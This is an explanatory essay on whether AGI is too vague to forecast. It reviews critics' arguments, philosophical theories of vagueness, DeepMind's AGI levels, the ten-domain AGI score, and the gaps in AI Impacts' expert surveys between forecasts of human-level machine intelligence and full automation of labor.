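The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender write in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that definitions of AGI "primarily suit the economic arrangements" of the people trying to build it, or else the mystique of fringe ideologies. They cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was also pursuing AGI, said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Hanna and Bender think the vagueness lets technology executives promise endless abundance while they collect investment and public money and avoid accountability.

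*Pathways to AGI* (2026) also calls the definitions that AI companies use "political instruments", and argues for treating AGI as a contested area of research rather than a milestone that the winning company can declare. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit critical of the AI industry, describes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has dismissed concerns about the climate impact of data centers by arguing that AI has the best chance of solving climate change. The institute adds that such claims are hard to contest when neither the definition of AGI nor its timescale is clear.

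These are good reasons to distrust a forecast from someone who is raising money. But a motive for using a term doesn't show that the term lacks meaning. Winegrowers in Champagne have a commercial interest in who may call a wine champagne, and an economist can still forecast how many bottles they will sell next year. The profit agreement is a terrible definition of intelligence, since a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product and lose money on a brilliant one. But an accountant could check whether a company had met it, and Hanna and Bender themselves call it much better defined than the alternatives.

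The bigger problem for forecasters is that whoever writes a definition can also replace it. According to the newsletter post *Why there is no AGI*, Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their deal on April 27, 2026. The old version let OpenAI's board declare that the company had achieved AGI and then cut off Microsoft's rights to its technology. The new one has a fixed date in 2032 instead. The companies may have had several reasons, but the change suggests that, with a lot of money at stake, they thought a fixed date was safer than arguing about AGI. When a definition can change, forecasters have to predict whether a company will choose to call its product AGI, though they can partly protect themselves by recording the definition on the day they make the forecast.

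Hanna and Bender also say that AGI does not refer to "any particular imminent technology". People who agree with them may decline to give a date to avoid lending credibility to a sales pitch. This is a coherent reason for refusing, but it concerns the effects of answering, so someone could understand the question and still refuse on these grounds.

### Khlaaf on scientific evaluation

Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that AGI is too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically", according to the AI Now Institute's *DeepMind's 145-page paper on AGI safety may not convince skeptics*. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer, similarly told Science News that with such a poorly defined goal, there is no roadmap for reaching it and no reliable way to identify it.

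*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) explains at greater length what Khlaaf thinks rigorous evaluation requires. The paper is about AI in weapons and infrastructure, but its reasoning also applies to AGI. A safety engineer starts with a particular use and sets a target based on the level of risk that society accepts for it. At the strictest of four standard levels, for example, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The engineer then gathers evidence that the system meets the target in the conditions where people will use it. Aviation authorities do this when they approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. They have no standard test for a "generic" vehicle, and Khlaaf and West think it makes equally little sense to infer from puzzles and general benchmarks that a model is fit for military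 command.

By the same reasoning, a test of general intelligence can't certify a machine for anything, because "general" doesn't name a use. This is a strong argument against letting a hospital rely on a model just for its high score on an AGI test, but a weaker one against forecasting. Hendrycks and colleagues name the abilities a machine must have to count as AGI and test each one. Khlaaf might say that their tests don't measure anything important, but a forecaster could still predict when a machine will pass them.

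In September 2026, speaking about predictions that AI will wipe out humanity, Khlaaf said that such claims must be falsifiable. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," AI Now Institute quotes her as saying. "AGI is coming soon" fails her standard for scientific claims, because the person making the claim can always say that the real thing is still on its way. Khlaaf therefore has a good reason to refuse a question that leaves AGI undefined. That reason doesn't apply when the question comes with a list of tests, because a forecast such as "A machine will pass every one of these tests by 2032" can be proved or disproved.

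### Kapoor and Narayanan on milestones

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a separate argument in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They say that even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI, nothing in particular would happen when a machine met it. They contrast this with the atomic bomb. When it exploded, the Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded, and it soon affected the war and world politics. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI to bring neither a clear sign of success nor such rapid effects.

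Their argument about economic effects comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay they wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A new ability has little effect on the economy until companies have built products around it, trained their staff and reorganized their work. This took decades with electricity and computers. They make a similar argument about danger by distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do (such as write difficult software), from power, which is what people let it do (such as spend money or direct experiments). Since people control how much power a system has, Kapoor and Narayanan see no level of capability at which humanity must lose control.

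Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that every kind of definition of AGI has a serious flaw. Definitions based on effects, such as OpenAI's, describe the state of the world more than the machine. Whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients, and no laboratory test can settle that. Definitions based on how a system works inside are hard to check. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to build systems that are good at the tests. They conclude that people could recognize AGI only in retrospect.

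AGI could still have an arrival date. The United Nations estimates that more than half of the world's people lived in urban areas for the first time in about 2007. Nobody noticed the moment, countries define "urban" differently, and the figure came from later estimates. But demographers had been forecasting the change for years. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, AGI may be similar, and a forecast would be possible but not very useful. An expert who agrees with them might skip the question for lack of interest.

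Kapoor and Narayanan themselves made two timeline forecasts in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they looked for points of agreement with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly transforms the world. All five defined "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans can, faster and more cheaply. They agreed that it would probably not arrive before 2029. Kapoor and Narayanan also said that for at least 50 years there would be many jobs that people do better than the best AI.

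Kapoor and Narayanan refused to look further ahead. They think that if strong AGI arrives gradually, no one can reasonably foresee that endpoint and plan for it. Their refusal seems to come from the difficulty of prediction rather than confusion about what AGI is, just as a meteorologist who knows what rain is won't say whether it will rain on a particular day next year.

One of their shorter-term judgments has held up well so far. In the same article, all five authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore experts on most existing benchmarks, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3, which GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved. Kapoor and Narayanan added that high scores would not make the corresponding jobs easy to automate. Astra's failure to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee is consistent with that view.

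Their opponents mainly dispute how slow the effects will be. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that the boldest users will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions while hospitals were still struggling with official AI tools for detecting sepsis. The group agrees that progress will be continuous, but points out that continuous progress can still be fast and dangerous. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers slow change from the lack of a sudden jump. If abilities improve fast enough, machines will meet the easy and the demanding definitions of AGI within a few years of each other, so the choice of definition will matter less and a forecast date will be more useful.

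### The 2026 version

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) present a later form of this position and introduce a new research organization called STABL. They chart responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. AI executives who expect a century of progress in a few years take only the potential seriously, while people who want to protect existing professions and institutions from AI take only the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and say few others do.

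Kapoor and colleagues present four theses about "advanced AI", none of which depends on a threshold called AGI. When people predict that superintelligent AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, critics often reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but ask whether trials could be made faster, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

The new essay gives more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan granted that this might have sudden effects and wanted early warning of it, but pointed out that either it or AGI could arrive without the other. Measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement is now the first item on the STABL research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They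 had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise regularly with better models. A forecaster could predict, without using the term AGI, the date by which reviewers will accept such a paper.

The emphasis on bottlenecks does make some dates harder to forecast, because they depend on choices that people haven't made yet. But forecasters can state which choices they are assuming, as central banks do when they forecast inflation, which depends partly on interest rates they will set themselves. Similarly, someone forecasting when AI will halve the time it takes to develop a drug could give one date if regulators accept simulated trials and a later one if they don't.

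## The view that AGI is vague but can still be forecast

Someone can defend AGI forecasts without showing that "AGI" has an exact meaning. Economists forecast recessions and doctors tell patients roughly when they will recover, although "recession" and "recovered" are both vague. On this view, the critics are right that AGI is vague, but that doesn't prevent anyone from forecasting it.

### A trip to the Bay Area

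Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made this case in June 2026 by comparing AGI to the Bay Area. To someone in Los Angeles, the Bay Area is a clear destination, and people start to disagree about where it begins only when they arrive. He argued that a growing dispute over a concept's boundary doesn't show that the concept was empty.

Gilroy, near the southern end of the nine counties usually counted as the Bay Area, is about five hours' drive from Los Angeles, and San Francisco is about six. A driver leaving Los Angeles for the Bay Area can say the trip will take "five or six hours", and the unclear border hardly affects the answer. In Gilroy, the same driver could say anything from "we're here" to "another hour". The border is as unclear as before, but the disputed stretch is now the whole remaining trip. People should therefore expect to argue more about a vague target as they get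 closer to it.

*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a bolder version of the argument, using the analogy of a holiday in New York. The travelers easily agree to buy plane tickets when they are far away. As they get closer, they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, and eventually which seats in which Broadway theater. The post concludes that people now argue so much about whether AGI exists because it is very near.

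One commenter replied that people also disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like, so by the same logic it must be upon us. This is a good objection to the post, because people can disagree about something for two thousand years without getting any closer to it. It is weaker against Irving, whose argument only requires that the dispute be compatible with AGI being a real destination. The history of the dispute also supports Irving. In 2005, people who argued about what AGI should mean still agreed that no existing machine had it. They began to disagree about particular machines only when those machines could write essays and computer code, as one would expect if the machines had reached an unclear border.

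Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes AGI in nearly the same way but draws the opposite conclusion. She thinks people should stop using the term. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She argues that the term was useful when the cloud was far away and the alternative was a program that could only filter spam or read zip codes, but that the best systems are now inside the cloud. Serious people said that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still think it is a decade or more away.

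Irving and Toner could both be right, because a term can refer to something real and still be useless to people who are already within the range it covers. For example, the Bay Area is a real place, but telling a passenger who is already in Oakland that the car is heading there doesn't help them work out where they are going.

Toner also argues that AI may meet one definition of AGI long before the next, because its abilities are so uneven. If AI had improved smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a human, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. This point is harder for Irving to accommodate, because his comparison relies on the Bay Area being small compared with the drive and all of it lying in the same direction. If half of the passengers wanted to go to San Francisco and the other half to Las Vegas, they would have to agree on a destination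 before leaving Los Angeles.

Progress toward one definition of AGI seems to be progress toward most of the others, since better models tend to be better at most things. It is less clear that the definitions would be met at around the same time. The survey by Grace and colleagues gave 2047 for a machine that can do every task and 2116 for one that can do every occupation, a gap of 69 years, when AGI was supposed to take only a few decades.

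### All tasks at expert level

In the "Foundational Objections" section of their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues address the objection that uneven abilities leave no single quantity to track. They reply that a definition requiring *all* tasks at human expert level is still coherent, because a machine either meets it or falls short on some tasks. Similarly, a student with excellent grades in seven required courses and a fail in the eighth has an uneven record but clearly hasn't graduated.

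They admit that it becomes hard to tell how much progress is left. A system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. If $T_j$ is the year in which machines reach expert level at task *j*, then the arrival year under this definition is

$$T_{\text{AGI}}=\max_j T_j,$$

the year of the slowest task. Suppose there are ten tasks, and machines master eight of them by 2026, the ninth in 2028 and the tenth in 2060. The share they have mastered is 80% in 2026 and 90% in 2028, and then it doesn't move for 32 years. Someone who extended the trend from the first two years would have predicted AGI in 2030. But if the last two tasks both depended on one missing ability, such as long-term memory, machines might master both in 2028. The figure for 2026 would be 80% in either case.

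This reply is also weaker than it seems. Sarma and colleagues mainly use a different definition of AGI, which requires "most economically valuable work", so they still face the problem of how to add tasks up. The all-tasks definition avoids that problem by being extremely demanding. No human is an expert at everything, and a single task that proved hard to automate could delay AGI until decades after machines had transformed the economy.

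Sarma and colleagues concede that the objections "have merit", but say they "do not eliminate the value of forecasting". They also think the field may be in what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't yet share standards for what counts as evidence. If so, more data might not settle their disputes. They recommend that forecasters say exactly what they are predicting and track several abilities instead of one threshold. Their review is itself a small example of AI's uneven ability, because language models drafted most of the text but the researchers had to remove citations to papers that did not exist.

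### Sharpening a vague word

Philosophers have a more general way to decide what anyone can safely say with a vague word. Kit Fine published the best-known version in 1975. A "sharpening" of a word is an exact border for it that respects all the clear cases. A man of two meters is clearly tall and a man of 1.5 meters clearly isn't, so someone could sharpen "tall" to mean over 1.75 meters, or over 1.82, but not over 1.4. A statement is true if it is true on every reasonable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

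On this theory, "a man of 1.78 meters is tall" is neither true nor false. But "if a man of 1.78 meters is tall, so is a man of 1.80 meters" is true, because it holds wherever anyone draws the line for "tall". So a statement can be definitely true even if it contains a vague word.

The same test works for forecasts. Suppose a forecaster is sure that machines will meet an easy definition of AGI in 2032, a moderate one in 2038 and a demanding one in 2060, and that these are the only reasonable definitions. The forecasts "not before 2030" and "by 2070" are then true on all three definitions, but "in 2038" is true only on the moderate one. A forecaster who publishes 2038 as a compromise, because it is the middle date, has chosen the moderate definition without saying so.

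Real forecasters are uncertain, so they would give each definition *s* its own curve $F_s(t)$, the probability that machines meet that definition by year *t*. Each curve has its own median. If the probabilities for 2045 are 90%, 60% and 20%, the forecaster can safely say that the chance of AGI by 2045 is at least

$$\min_s F_s(2045)=20\%,$$

and at most 90%. The average of the three is about 57%, but that isn't the probability of meeting any of the definitions.

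The theory also has the strange consequence that a forecaster who insists AGI must arrive at some time and a critic who says no date is correct can both be right. "There is a year in which AGI will arrive" is true on every sharpening, since each supplies a year, but no particular year is right on all of them. Some philosophers think this is a reason to reject the theory. Timothy Williamson, for example, holds that vague words have exact borders that nobody can know. If he is right, AGI has an exact arrival date, but people might never be able to identify it.

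The forecast that AGI will not arrive before 2030 is no longer as safe as it sounds. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition. If they are right under even one reasonable definition, the forecast is not true under all of them.

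A defender can reply that any definition today's systems meet is too weak to be reasonable. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers a definition under which people would rather hire an AI than a human for almost any job, and says AI clearly hasn't met it. Some people say the raw intelligence already exists and only needs the right software around it. Todd answers that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that if nobody has built the software yet, AGI doesn't exist yet either. This is persuasive if AGI is supposed to replace workers, but less so to someone like Agüera y Arcas, who uses the term to mean breadth alone.

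In 2005, a forecaster could have said that AGI would not arrive before 2015 without first defining it, because the claim was safe under every proposed definition. Five people writing in Asterisk had to define "strong AGI" before they could say that it would probably not arrive before 2029.

Claims about trends can also pass the test. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date moved earlier by 13 years for a machine that can do every task and by 48 years for the full automation of labor. The size of the change depends heavily on the definition, but researchers came to expect the event sooner under both definitions. Sarma and colleagues therefore rate the direction of forecasts as a highly robust signal and specific years as a weak one.

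### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Instead of considering every sharpening, researchers can write some of them down and give them names. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, did this at Google DeepMind. They examined nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

- A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works inside or whether it is conscious.
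- It should cover both the range of tasks and the quality of the work.
- It should require the ability to learn new skills, but not a body.
- A system that could do the work should count even if laws or customs stop people from using it.
- The tests should resemble tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score.
- There should be a series of stages instead of one finish line, as there is for self-driving cars.

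The fourth principle partly addresses Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about definitions that depend on what people allow a machine to do, but it can still be hard to test whether a system could do a task without letting it try.

To classify a system, an evaluator compares it with adults on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each comparison includes only adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing leaves out people who don't know English. The system's level is the highest one it reaches on *most* of the tasks. The table shows the levels above "No AI", with the earlier definitions that Morris and colleagues match to them.

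| Level | Standard on most cognitive tasks | Earlier definitions at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig: language models are already AGI |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Shane Legg: a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults | |
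| Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | Better than 99% of skilled adults | OpenAI: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | |

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "competent" at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only "emerging" at most others, including mathematics. They therefore called it "Emerging AGI".

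The last column helps forecasters because it shows that someone who says AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who expects it in 2040 may be talking about different levels. A pollster can then ask both of them about the same one. But the levels are still vague, because they have no fixed list of tasks. Morris and colleagues wrote that unambiguous classification would need a standard set of tests, and Morris told Scientific American that finding the right tasks was still "an active area of research". A system that matches the median skilled adult on 60 tasks out of 100 is Competent if "most" means more than half, but not if it means nine in ten.

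Google DeepMind has since begun to fill this gap. Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and propose a procedure for comparing AI systems with people on each one. In the public announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a competition for outsiders to build the tests. They say only that they "hypothesize" that these faculties will be important for general intelligence.

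### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems out of 100%, where 100% is AGI. The score covers ten domains, worth 10% each, drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities according to how people's test scores vary together. The paper divides each domain into narrower abilities with their own shares. In reasoning, for example, induction (working out a rule from examples) is worth 4%, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth 2% each, and planning and adapting when an unstated rule changes are worth 1% each. An evaluator tests the system on every ability and adds up the points.

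| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

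GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, such as yesterday's conversation or an address the user mentioned that morning. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such a gap by letting a model reread a huge amount of text each time instead of giving it a memory. This is expensive and fails on work that builds on weeks of experience, but it can make a system look more general than it is and lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

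The definition is clear enough for its authors to forecast with it. In October 2025 they wrote that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so nobody could check the forecast against newer official scores. Anyone may grade a model, but the tests vary in precision, and the authors expect different graders to reach different totals.

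The total also depends on how graders combine the domains. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets brilliant mathematics make up for having no memory. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages,

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_i$ is the score in domain *i*. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak domains count for more, until the result is simply the lowest score. Fourati used GPT-5's total from the first version of the paper, which was 58%. With *p* = 0.5 it becomes 50%. With *p* = 0 the formula turns into the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, and GPT-5 gets 16%. With *p* = −1 it gets 0%. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1 and gives 24%.

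Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic because it is closer to GPT-5's results on a difficult reasoning test, where versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since the test measures one kind of reasoning, while Fourati wants to measure balance across ten domains. The 16% is even less reliable. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero for memory with a tiny number, in effect a millionth of full marks. Using a thousandth instead would raise the same model's score to about 31%.

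The choice of average also affects how fast progress seems to a forecaster. Fourati considers an imaginary successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for storing memories. The ordinary average rises from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%, closing nearly half of the remaining gap.

But all of these averages give the same arrival date for AGI, because each reaches 100% only when every domain does. Changing the weights doesn't alter this, as long as every domain keeps some weight. The argument that nobody can weigh the abilities neutrally is therefore a good reason to ignore the claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, but it doesn't affect the arrival date under this definition. Like the all-tasks definition, the ten-domain score defines the arrival of AGI more clearly than it measures progress toward it.

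### Who chose the domains

The arrival date of AGI depends on the domains, the tests and the standard for full marks, so it matters who chose them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* separates two stages. In the first, psychologists developed the underlying theory to describe people, long before GPT-5. No AI company could have designed it to suit its own product, and nobody can drop long-term memory unnoticed because models are bad at it. In the second stage, Hendrycks and colleagues made the choices specific to AI, such as how to adapt the tests and weigh the results.

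"A Definition of AGI" has 33 authors, including Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence it uses, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. They acknowledge that the ten abilities they score could reasonably be weighted differently and that the total "could be misleading". A system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

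The ten-domain definition answers part of the critics' case. It requires only that a machine match a person in each domain, so it doesn't depend on there being "one magic thing" called intelligence, which Gopnik denies. It also answers the complaint that AGI is whatever companies find convenient.

It doesn't show that these are the right ten domains. Like *g*, the theory comes from differences among people, so it can miss abilities that nearly everyone has. These may include knowing what a colleague really wants or keeping a project going for a month, and a machine could lack them. The list can also include abilities that general intelligence doesn't require. Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and movement but kept hearing, so a deaf professor would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that the professor lacked general intelligence.

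Other experts who started from psychology chose different abilities. Google DeepMind's ten faculties include attention and metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking), which Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat as separate domains. They do have separate domains for mathematics and speed, which aren't among DeepMind's faculties. Both lists include memory, reasoning and perception in some form, so the choice isn't arbitrary, but a machine could master every ability on one list years before it mastered every ability on the other.

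Critics who call AGI contested would expect people to disagree about which abilities belong on the list, because the choice depends partly on what they want the machine for. A forecaster can still make a prediction by specifying a list, but whoever writes a list can't make everyone else adopt it. When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus didn't cite the ten-domain score he had helped write. According to AGI Society, he pointed to a test he had devised with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which success at eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

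## How much the date depends on the wording of the question

A pollster can measure how much the definition of AGI affects forecasts by giving two definitions to two randomly chosen groups and comparing the dates they give. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led surveys of AI researchers that do this. In 2023, the group given one definition forecast a 50% chance by 2047, and the group given the other forecast a 50% chance by 2116. The 69-year gap is the best evidence that people who give dates for AGI may not all mean the same thing by it.

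### Who answered, and what they read

For the first survey, in 2016, AI Impacts and its academic partners wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 responded. In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the recent authors at the same two conferences, and 738 took part. In October 2023 it tried to reach everyone who had published the previous year at any of six leading venues. It found 20,066 email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 responses.

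The survey randomly gave each respondent one of two questions. The larger group got the every-task definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while the smaller group got "full automation of labor", defined as the point when it is possible to build machines that do every occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers". Both groups read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) labels the two sets of questions "HLMI basic" and "HLMI via jobs", which suggests that its designers saw them as two ways of asking about the same thing.

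The questions differed in two other ways. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The occupations group, unlike the HLMI group, first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then do the same for an occupation they expected to be among the last.

Grace and colleagues give these combined forecasts for the three surveys:

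| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on full automation | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50% years | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

### Why the gap is a puzzle

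The dates are in the wrong order. Being a surgeon seems to be a complicated task, or a bundle of simpler ones, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If $T_j$ is again the year in which machines master task *j*, then

$$\max_{j\,\in\,\text{occupations}} T_j\;\le\;\max_{j\,\in\,\text{all tasks}} T_j,$$

and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Someone who expects to have read every book in a library by 2047 can't expect to finish its novels in 2116.

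No respondent made this mistake, because each saw only one of the questions. But random assignment makes the two groups similar, so the people who gave the HLMI dates would probably have given much later ones if asked the other question.

The same puzzle appears on a smaller scale elsewhere in the 2023 survey. Respondents forecast when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks, one of which was to carry out a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 19 years. But they expected the occupation of "AI researcher" to take longer to automate than any of the 39 tasks, including solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which they put 27 years away.

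### Asking for a year or for a probability

Wording matters even when the definition stays the same. Half of the respondents named years for set probabilities of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the other half gave probabilities for set years. Both methods describe the same beliefs, so the answers should agree. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that people who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it at 2057. The second method produced later dates in all three surveys. The researchers don't know which method is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

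This also happens with clearly defined events. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) looks at the answers about retail salespeople. The typical respondent asked for a probability for 2043 said 50%, but when respondents were asked for the year with a 50% chance, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Everyone knows what a retail salesperson is, so the effect probably comes from how people handle probabilities. It isn't evidence against the concept of AGI, although a critic might take it as a sign that nobody knows what HLMI means.

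### How solid the 2116 figure is

Adamczewski also published the raw answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting. The medians are:

| | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

So the statistics didn't create the gap, but the exact year 2116 is much less reliable than the gap itself. The people who gave probabilities gave none for any date after 2073, and the median respondent among them gave full automation only a 10% chance by then. The researchers used curves to extrapolate the rest. If the yearly chance is constant, a 10% chance within 50 years puts the 50% point 329 years away. If the yearly chance instead grows in proportion to the time that has passed, the 50% point is 128 years away. Both curves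 start out close to the 0% and 2% that the median respondent gave for 10 and 20 years.

The average also hides how divided respondents were about full automation. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster who thought it almost impossible by then and another who thought it almost certain. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the averaged curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Answers about HLMI were less polarized but still varied widely. Among those who named years, the middle 70% put a 50% chance of HLMI between 7 and 50 years away. Yet when AI Impacts asked some respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much", which looks like the illusion of consensus that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe.

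Adamczewski suggests merging the answers to both questions, which gives a median of 2073. This would stop people from quoting only the earlier date, as most reports of the survey do. But merging the answers makes sense only if both groups were forecasting the same event. If they were forecasting different events, 2073 isn't an estimate of when either will happen.

In a third approach, AI Impacts asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it. If someone joined six years ago and thinks the area has come a quarter of the way, the rest would take 18 years at the same speed. The median extrapolation was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human-level performance, not just the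 median one.

### Three explanations

The first explanation is that human-level AI is an incoherent idea. If the phrase describes nothing, respondents can only react to the associations of the words, and a small change in wording could move the date by decades. If so, the dates should also drift from survey to survey. The HLMI date was almost the same in 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier after a year that included the release of ChatGPT. In 2017 another researcher, Toby Walsh, asked other experts a nearly identical question. Grace and colleagues report that Walsh's medians were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, compared with 2057 for their own respondents. This stability is evidence against incoherence, although people could also agree on a date for a meaningless event if they had all heard the same date somewhere. The full automation date did drift, from 2138 to 2164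 to 2116, even though that question asks about occupations, which seem more concrete than "every task". Some of that drift may be due to the small groups in the first two surveys.

The second explanation is that respondents answered carelessly, and there is good evidence that some did. In 2023, 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, as if a machine were less likely to exist by 2043 than by 2033, and the researchers threw those answers out. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. But random mistakes should make some dates too early and others too late, so they wouldn't explain why respondents put full automation more than 60 years after HLMI in three surveys in a row.

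The third explanation is that the two questions are different, at least as respondents understood them. In the LessWrong post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee discusses several possible differences.

One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI group had to ignore the possibility of major disruption to science. If respondents expect a catastrophe to delay AI, this could explain the later dates for full automation. The post doubts this explanation, and the raw answers make it very unlikely. The median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. For disruption alone to explain that gap, the chance that science escapes it could be at most 2/30, or about 7%, so researchers would have to be at least 93% sure of a major disruption within two decades.

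Respondents may also have read "full automation of labor" as a world in which machines have replaced everyone, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. In that case, they were predicting that employers will keep hiring people for decades after machines can do every job better and more cheaply. This is an easy mistake to make. Sarma and colleagues make it in their review, where they write that the full automation estimate requires "not just capability but also economic deployment".

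Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. If physical work were why respondents put full automation in the next century, they should have named plumbers or roofers as the last to be automated. Some may have, but the most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by scientists with 77. Healthcare, which does involve a lot of manual work, came third with 56.

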